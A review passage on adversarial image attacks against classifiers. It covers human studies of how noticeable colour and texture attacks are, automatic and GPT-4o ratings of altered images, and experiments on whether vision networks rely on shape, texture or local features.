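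The pairing may be one reason for the low sensitivity. There were only 200 altered images, so at least 400 of the 600 pairs must have combined two different photographs rather than an image and its own original. Workers seem to have chosen partly by subject. They picked cAdv's images of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time and its images of photocopiers 30% of the time. With faint noise the figures were 75% and 27%, so the preference had little to do with the attack. A worker who finds photocopiers unconvincing will reject one whether or not it has been altered, and such choices pull the overall score towards 50%.

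### Rating one image at a time

Fazlija and colleagues recruited people who reported normal colour vision and fluent English. Participants then had to read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake and find the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these pairs with an ordinary photo editor so as not to favour any attack. In the first of the six experiments, 17 of the 128 people invited failed the colour test. Some were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind, because many never chose the option "I don't see a digit". The experiment ultimately counted ratings from 74 people.

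Each participant rated 50 real photographs, 50 images altered by a single attack and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted photographs, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. They drew the images at random, so a participant might not have seen the original of an altered image.

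### Why finding no difference is not enough

Someone who claims that an attack is imperceptible has to show that people rate altered and real images about the same. An ordinary significance test can't show this. It assumes there is no difference, and a small or noisy study may fail to reject that assumption even when the difference is large. Suppose real images score 0.4 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.89. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but a true gap of 0.8 would fit the data just as well as no gap.

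Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. Let D be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. To call the two equivalent, researchers must reject both of these hypotheses:

- D is below −0.2, so people rate the altered images as clearly more real.
- D is above 0.2, so people rate the real images as clearly more real.

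This procedure is called two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, a gap passes only if the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. A gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 passes because its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, but the gap of 0.4 in the earlier example fails.

The tolerance of 0.2 comes from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the three experiments on colour attacks. In the most variable experiment, the groups' average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The tolerance therefore reflects how much average ratings of real photographs vary by chance, not how large a difference matters in practice.

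No attack came close to passing the equivalence test. For cAdv, the gap was 0.92 − (−1.67) = 2.59, about 13 times the tolerance of 0.2. The smallest gap among the six attacks was 0.59 − (−0.52) = 1.11, for AdvPP, a diffusion attack that tends to sharpen edges slightly. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists, but the p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 for all six attacks, so a test in the other direction would firmly reject a gap of 0.2 or less.

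### Visibility and success

The table shows the ratings alongside each attack's success rate. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and participants rated only images that fooled it.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
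| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Real photographs got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments than in the other four, apparently because people begin to doubt real images when altered ones are harder to spot. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, about eight seconds per image instead of six. Because the ratings of real photographs vary between experiments, the gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better measure than the rating of altered images alone. The hue shift is slightly more noticeable than ACA when measured by this gap, although it looks slightly less noticeable from the altered images' ratings.

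Fazlija and colleagues' results hint at a trade-off between an attack's success rate and how well it escapes notice, although they conclude that the two don't correlate. Ranking the six attacks by success and by gap gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (identical orders would give 1). Natural Color Fool is the most successful and most visible attack, while AdvPP is the least successful and least visible. Six attacks are too few to rule out chance, but a seventh that the researchers tested later, GA-DMI-FSA, fits the pattern. It prepares images on other networks and tries to keep the change as small as possible. It fooled the target on only 3.6% of the photographs and had a gap of 1.01, both lower than for any of the first six.

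### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model to attack may explain part of the disagreement. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained one is harder to fool, so an attack that keeps changing an image until the model fails may have to change it more. Fazlija and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the original papers may have shown flattering examples. In their own images, cAdv left distinct patches of colour and Natural Color Fool tinted whole pictures, while the samples in the original papers showed the same effects more faintly. Larger changes were probably also needed because the model classified the starting photographs with high confidence, although accepting any wrong label would have allowed smaller changes.

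To check whether their results depended on the model they attacked, Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered images through four ordinary networks and counted how many each image fooled. Within each attack, this count was almost unrelated to how modified the image looked to people, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as a sign that the visibility of the changes isn't specific to the target model. However, all of these images were made to fool an adversarially trained model, so finding out how visible the changes would be with an ordinary target would require new images and new ratings.

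Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Bhattad and colleagues gave workers three seconds to judge which of two pictures looked realistic. Fazlija and colleagues' participants had no time limit and had joined a study called "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions listed filters, odd colours and unusually sharp edges as signs of editing, and told participants to rate images with unnatural colouring as modified even if the colouring was consistent. A person could therefore reasonably find a slightly green photograph realistic but still rate it as modified.

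This difference probably matters at least as much as the choice of model, but neither study separates their effects. Showing the same cAdv images in both formats could do so. The settings are already close, since Fazlija and colleagues used the version of cAdv that scored 47.3% in the earlier test.

For now, the later study is the better guide to what a reviewer looking for edited pictures would notice. The earlier study's conditions are closer to a quick glance, but its mismatched pairs make the result hard to interpret. Participants in both studies knew that some images weren't genuine, so neither study measures how often people notice changes unprompted.

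### How other studies put the question

The choice of answers given to participants can greatly change a study's result. *IAP* (2025), which introduces an attack that changes only a small patch of the image, describes a test on 28 people with a background in machine learning. They saw pairs of images and could say that the left one, the right one, both or neither had been altered. They correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs. If they had been forced to choose one image, and everyone who saw no difference had guessed, they would have mistaken the altered image for the clean one about 47.9% of the time, almost the same as cAdv's score. The same participants correctly identified 94.5% of the images from a cruder patch attack, so they could report visible changes in this format.

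People who rate images one at a time don't necessarily suspect all of them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 paper on models that combine vision and language, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when the noise limit was 16/255, and 27.4% when it was 8/255. People can therefore miss faint noise even when they are looking for it, whereas participants in Fazlija and colleagues' study noticed most of the colour changes.

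A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, each with a norm bound of 16/255. Ten participants picked out 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so attacks with an equal bound can differ in how visible they are. The percentages are only relative, however, because participants had to select exactly 20 of the 40 images, which fixed the average at 50%. They believed that half the images were clean, but all 40 were altered.

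Shamsabadi and colleagues also asked the 33 people in their FilterFool test to compare the ordinary filtered version of a photograph with FilterFool's imitation. Participants saw both versions with the original for seven seconds, and 83% of their answers were that the two versions looked the same. The test used 15 images for each of four filters, chosen to include close and less close imitations. Pairs of identical images would have helped to interpret the other 17% of answers, because people sometimes report differences that aren't there.

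Participants could see that both versions had been filtered, so this result doesn't mean that people would mistake a FilterFool image for an untouched photograph. An attacker may not need them to, because a moderator who notices an ordinary-looking filter has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

### Automatic quality scores

To avoid the cost of human studies, many researchers rely on automatic image-quality scores. Fazlija and colleagues compared several of these scores with their participants' ratings. One was a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance that uses features from DINOv2, where lower values are supposed to be better. The next table lists the attacks in order of how modified participants judged the images to be, from least to most. The last column gives the share of altered images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated as modified.

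| Attack | Altered images (approximate) | Average human rating | Fréchet distance | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 240 | −0.52 | 1,865 | 29% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 420 | −1.06 | 1,329 | 89% |
| ACA | 1,270 | −1.16 | 793 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | −1.39 | 696 | 89% |
| cAdv | 910 | −1.67 | 548 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 2,730 | −1.69 | 147 | 95% |

The Fréchet distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because the distance tends to come out too high for small sets of images, and an attack that rarely succeeded left few images to measure. Apart from cAdv, the attacks with more images always had lower distances.

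The number of images is probably not the whole explanation. Song and colleagues started from the same 1,000 photographs for every attack and used the original Fréchet Inception Distance. For images made to fool the network Swin, Natural Color Fool scored 41, better than DiffAttack at 53 and ACA at 66. Natural Color Fool changes only the colours of objects, while the diffusion attacks redraw the picture, so redrawn detail may raise the distance more than strange colours do. Song and colleagues also used five scores calculated from each picture alone. All five ranked Natural Color Fool below the two diffusion attacks, as people did. This is only one comparison, but the agreement suggests that such scores should be tested more fully against human ratings.

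Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 scores that compare each altered image with its original. TOPIQ was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. SSIM's correlation for the hue shift was 0.07.

Noise in the human ratings explains some of these low correlations. Participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 Natural Color Fool images, so most images had only one or two ratings, and even a perfect score couldn't match their averages very closely. AdvPP is a fairer test because its images had about ten ratings each, but the highest correlation there was TOPIQ's 0.10. These scores therefore can't replace people for judging whether an attack is noticeable.

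### GPT-4o as a first check

GPT-4o received much the same instructions as the participants and rated each image separately on the same scale, on which positive ratings meant "real". It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to about 90% or more of the altered images from four attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was +0.50, while the participants' average was −0.52.

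GPT-4o therefore failed on the two attacks with the smallest gaps in the human ratings, where a reliable second measure would have been most useful. If it flags most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too, and researchers can skip a full study, which costs about $293 per attack compared with at most $5 for GPT-4o. But researchers can't infer much about what people would see if it rates the images as real. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but researchers would have to check them against human ratings in the same way.

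### Noticing a change and misreading the object

Bhattad et al., Fazlija et al. and Shamsabadi et al. all measured whether people notice the editing. None of them asked participants to name the object, so their results don't show whether the altered images kept their correct labels.

This matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. ACA's images also fooled other networks far more often than those from the other attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 98.9% of the original photographs correctly but only 26.6% of the ACA images, and more than half of the ACA images fooled all four ordinary networks. Some of these images may no longer show the original object. If so, the original label no longer applies to them, and ACA's success rate is too high.

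In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) tested whether people misidentify the main subject of adversarial images. They generated images of a particular subject, such as a backpack or a dog, and added a less prominent object to the background to help mislead the classifier. Three annotators looked at each of 5,400 images and chose the main subject from four labels: the true subject, the attacker's target class and two unrelated options. The majority chose the true subject for all but two images.

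The result is strong evidence that people could still recognise the subject, although choosing from four labels is easier than naming an object unprompted. It is weaker evidence that the classifier was wrong, because the researchers tried to add an object from the target class to a third of the images. If the background contains a zebra, the label "zebra" is correct for something in the picture, even if it isn't the main subject. The 5,400 images also include attacks that failed to fool the classifier. The annotators didn't judge whether the images looked edited, so the added objects could have been obvious.

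In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered by geometric masks that had fooled some of the tested models especially often. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. People can therefore recognise an object even when the pattern laid over it is plainly visible, though the sample was tiny and there were only ten very distinct classes.

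## Experiments on the visual features people and classifiers use

One possible reason classifiers fail on recoloured or retextured photographs is that they recognise objects by different features than people do. The best-known version of this idea is that standard ImageNet classifiers rely on texture, such as fur, skin or fabric, while people rely on shape. This idea is based largely on one experiment from 2018. Later experiments suggest that these classifiers depend heavily on local features, but many of those features are small shapes rather than textures.

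### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made cue-conflict images, whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture while matching its Gram matrices to those of another. Their best-known example combines the layout of a cat photograph with the texture of a close-up of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the combined picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

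The full test used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and knife. All four networks in the study had labelled every source image correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

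Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. In the instructions, the researchers did not mention shape or texture, and they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels into the 16 categories.

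The result is a single number, the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N_texture is the number that match the texture's. Suppose a network classifies 200 images and assigns 30 to the shape's category, 90 to the texture's and 80 to other categories. Its shape bias is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%, because the calculation leaves out the 80 answers that match neither.

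People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Ten other people still gave a substantial share of shape answers when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the networks' preference for texture depends on their training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. A network has little need to learn whole shapes to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. A modified ResNet-50 that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of them.

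### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict images did not test the networks fairly. One objection is that the "texture" in these images includes other cues. For example, one image of a boat with the texture of chairs contains visible pieces of chair. For man-made categories, Geirhos and colleagues had used groups of whole objects as textures, such as many bottles side by side. A network that labels such an image "bottle" may be responding to small bottle shapes. The same ambiguity affects the texture attack tAdv, because Gram matrices from deeper layers also record small shapes.

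A later study found that people have trouble identifying these textures too. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with each other more about shape (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73) than about texture (0.29), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People in the original test may therefore have almost always chosen shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

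Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image. In a picture that combines an aeroplane with clocks, the clock pattern covers the sky as well as the plane. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so areas with no evidence for the shape's category still add evidence for the texture's category.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background, and shape bias rose substantially across the networks. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the rise from training on repainted images. Removing the background texture also gives the object a cleaner outline, so the amount of texture may not explain the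 whole rise.

The remaining objection is that the icons people clicked on were simple silhouettes, which may have encouraged participants to match shapes when they were unsure. This is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with words instead of icons, so the size of any effect is unknown. The results from participants who were told to choose textures don't resolve this either, because those participants used the same icons.

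### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs instead of setting cues against each other. They left the other cues as intact as possible and measured how much accuracy remained. A network that labels 90% of the original photographs correctly and 45% of the altered ones keeps 50% of its accuracy.

The researchers disrupted shape with patch shuffling, which cuts an image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 3 by 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these breaks up the object's outline, which the researchers call its global shape, but leaves many of its parts whole. A 6 by 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and also disrupts local shape, because it cuts through the parts. Fur and feathers remain visible inside the squares with both grids.

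They used bilateral filtering to weaken texture. An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, which smears edges. A bilateral filter gives less weight to neighbours whose colour is very different from the pixel's own. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and three neighbours have 90, 104 and 230. A plain average of the four is 131. If the filter gives the bright neighbour almost no weight, the result is about 98. The small variations disappear, but the edge next to the bright pixel stays sharp.

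The researchers tested 20 people on 800 photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph: the original, one of the two shuffled versions, the smoothed version or a greyscale version. About four people therefore judged each version of a photograph. Participants chose from a list of category names, not icons, and could also answer "not clear".

The table shows how much accuracy people and networks kept. The standard ResNet-50 had only basic training, while the modern one was trained for longer with more varied image alterations.

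| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
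| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shape. If it recognised objects mainly by texture, it should have done better on the scrambled pictures, which keep their texture. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the scrambled pictures. The human sample is small, but the uncertainty in each figure is less than two percentage points, far smaller than the gap between people and the model.

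The comparison between texture and local shape is less reliable, because the researchers removed much more local shape than texture. By their measures, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure. These measures aren't on a common scale, but a stronger filter would probably have reduced the network's accuracy more.

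Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the shuffle. With a 4 by 4 grid, it scored 81% and 55%. The seams also interrupt some real edges, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the false ones, but the seams may account for much of the drop in accuracy. People are probably better at ignoring them. The modern ResNet-50 may also be less sensitive to them, because its training included pictures with pieces cut out or replaced.

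A test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes ranked the features in the same order, but the losses in accuracy were larger. The standard network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and 24% when local shape was scrambled. Telling apart two breeds of dog probably takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a car. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

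### Preference under conflict and reliance in ordinary images

Cue-conflict tests measure preference, which is the cue that decides the answer when two cues disagree. Preference can differ completely from reliance, which suppression tests measure as how much accuracy depends on a cue in an otherwise ordinary photograph.

Suppose a network gives a category 4 points if the shape matches and 5 if the texture matches. If a filter removes the texture from a photograph of a cat, "cat" still wins by 4 points to 0. But if the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 5 points to 4. The network classifies every such image by its texture, so its shape bias is 0%, although it can recognise every cat by shape alone.

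People favour overall shape when it conflicts with another cue, but they can usually recognise objects without it. They choose shape in 96% of cue-conflict answers, yet they keep 96.5% of their accuracy when a 3 by 3 shuffle of the image breaks up the outline.

The difference matters for attacks because recolouring or retexturing a photograph usually weakens the original cue and adds a misleading one. The standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, so it can mostly do without colour, but the wrong colours might still mislead it. Suppression tests more closely match the effects of blur, dim light or a black-and-white camera.

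### Recognising the whole object

Doshi and colleagues isolated the arrangement of an object's parts, which neither of the previous tests does. They used visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. To make this pair, a diffusion model removes noise from both arrangements at once, steering one towards "wolf" and the other towards "elephant". The local textures are the same in both pictures, so a network can distinguish the animals only by how the pieces are arranged.

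The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. Their Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. Guessing would get about one pair in 81 right. The standard ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right, or 16.7%. BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image, got no more than four pairs right, so the details where the pieces meet aren't enough to solve the task.

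Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, shape bias explained only about 41% of the variation in that score. A network with a high shape bias may therefore use texture less without being any better at recognising whole shapes.

The texture-bias claim holds for images in which shape and texture conflict. When style transfer gives an object the texture of another category, older ImageNet networks classify the image by its texture far more often than people do, though texture in the background exaggerates the gap. The claim that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture is much weaker, because they do badly on images that keep the texture but lose local shape. Texture bias is also not built into convolutional networks, since training on different images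 can reverse it. The results fit better with networks that use many small features, including both textures and small shapes, and take little account of how the parts fit together.

### How training and design change feature use

In the suppression test, modern training raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept with scrambled local shape from 28% to 62%, without changing the network's design. However, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had modern training and kept less than a quarter of their accuracy.

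Shape bias can stay the same despite such changes because it is a ratio. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The ratio can also be based on very few answers. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks' top answers matched the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

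The REFINED-BIAS benchmark scores shape and texture separately. Ten of its 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry or cheetah. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. In a test, 66 people were 99% accurate on the shapes and 87% accurate on the textures.

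The score is 1 divided by the correct label's rank among all the network's answers, averaged over all images. If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. The next table compares four versions of ResNet-50.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
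| Modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 64% |

The modern recipe improved both scores but hardly changed shape bias. Adversarial training nearly tripled shape bias but lowered both scores, so an adversarially trained network's high shape bias is poor evidence that it recognises shapes well. The standard network did about equally well on both cues, which agrees with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that it does not rely strongly on texture.

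REFINED-BIAS takes its shape and texture scores from different categories, so the balance between them depends on which categories the researchers picked. When they tried less distinctive categories, most of the expected differences between training methods were no longer statistically significant. Outlines on a black background also look very different from photographs, so part of the modern network's gain may come from a greater tolerance for unusual images. However, the suppression test found a similar improvement using photographs.

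Transformers aren't necessarily better at recognising shapes. In the suppression test, ViT performed much like the modern ResNet-50. In the anagram test, a ViT trained on ordinary labels solved 17 of the 72 pairs, only five more than the standard ResNet-50. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned to match images with captions, solved 56, although its ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same as the ViT's. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, solved 44. Language therefore isn't necessary for a high score, and the number of training images may matter as much as the captions.

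Doshi and colleagues also showed how DINOv2 uses the arrangement of parts. A transformer divides an image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. The anagram score dropped sharply when the researchers limited attention in the middle layers to patches at most two steps away, but barely changed when they allowed attention only between more distant patches. The ViT trained on labels depended less on these long-range connections.

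Models trained with language are closer to people in the other tests too. CLIP's results in the suppression test were almost the same as people's, at 76% for scrambled local shape and 95% for smoothed texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to models that answer questions about pictures. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with about 60% for CLIP on its own. Shape bias also depended partly on the wording of the question, ranging from 49% to 72% as the wording changed.

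Newer experiments have broadly similar results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that vision networks rely markedly less on texture and more on shape when language guides their training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. It also finds that shape bias varies widely between objects, which an average hides.

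Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison with people in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, testing open vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on other kinds of conflict. One test combined the broad light and dark areas of one picture with the edges and fine detail of another. People named the object in the broad areas 79.5% of the time, compared with 60% for InternVL3.5-8B, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 42% and 44% for two versions of Gemma 4. Asking the models to attend to the broad areas raised their figures by only 7 to 15 percentage points.

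This result shows that current models can weight visual cues quite differently from people and from one another. It isn't evidence of a texture bias, because fine detail includes outlines as well as texture.

### Medical and satellite images

Most of this research uses photographs of everyday objects. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five sets of medical images and five sets of satellite or aerial images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

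relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten equally likely classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so a network that falls from 90% to 50% has a relative accuracy of (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 50%.

Medical networks depended more on colour. Converting the images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most of the sets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Smoothing the texture moderately reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and retinas. Satellite and aerial networks depended most on texture, and smoothing it substantially reduced accuracy on all five sets. This makes sense because fields and housing estates have repeating patterns but no fixed outline. Scrambling shape reduced accuracy less in both domains than it did with everyday photographs.

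For satellite and aerial images, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the losses from removing texture or colour by up to 20%. Two systems that do the same job may therefore have different weaknesses, depending on how their developers trained them.

A car is still a car after a hue shift, but colour can be part of the diagnosis in a picture of a skin lesion or a stained tissue slide. Researchers therefore can't assume that a medical image keeps its correct label when they recolour it.

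## Tests of whether feature use explains the failures

Networks and people use different visual features, but that doesn't prove the difference causes the networks' errors on altered images. A network that prefers texture might fail on a recoloured photograph for some other reason. To test for a cause, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing which features a network learns and checking whether its errors change. Most such experiments have measured errors on faint noise, blur or simulated weather, so they give only indirect evidence about colour and texture attacks.

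### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that faint noise fools networks because it alters patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

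E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a feature's average agreement is 0.5, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8 on every image. The average falls to −0.3, so the feature now indicates the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using it.

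Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a class for it, such as "cat".
2. Add a small, norm-bounded change that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Store the image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network only on images made in this way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

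When the researchers chose the classes at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. When they chose the classes by a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog to the cat class, the new network scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

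The fixed-rule result is the more convincing of the two, despite its lower score. A network that relied on the visible appearance of dogs would call every dog in the test a cat and get almost nothing right. The second network's correct answers must therefore come from the small changes, which means that similar patterns also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If the changes had only exploited quirks in the first network's weights, they would not have helped the second network classify new photographs.

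The same idea helps to explain transfer, since networks that pick up the same non-robust features would be open to the same attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples transferred from another network.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, and argues that useful features should support good general-purpose representations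 on their own.

These features may be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would fit the suppression tests, in which networks depended heavily on small local shapes.

The norm bound is essential to the experiment because it keeps the visible features in the original class. Which features count as robust also depends on the changes allowed. Noise limited to 4/255 can shift average greenness by at most 4/255, but a hue rotation can turn all the green to purple. If a network uses greenness to recognise golf carts, that feature is fairly robust to small noise but not at all robust to recolouring. The experiment does not show whether the blue-road attack exploited a feature of that kind.

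### Stylised training without the shape explanation

Training on photographs repainted in the style of paintings raises a network's shape bias and makes it more robust to noise and blur. Many researchers inferred that the increased shape bias causes the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by looking for training images that would produce one effect without the other.

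They trained ResNet-18 networks on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Some networks also learned from stylised photographs and others from edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. An edge map keeps the outline and removes nearly all the texture, so if shape bias were the cause, edge maps should help at least as much as stylised photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape, and its average accuracy over 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, frost and pixelation.

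| Extra training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers more than training on stylised photographs did, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The most accurate network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised images help because they vary a picture's appearance while keeping it fairly close to a natural photograph, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Edge maps look very unlike photographs, which could have cancelled out some benefit of learning shape, but that wouldn't explain why adding them to stylised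 training raised shape answers from 34 to 62 and lowered accuracy by six points.

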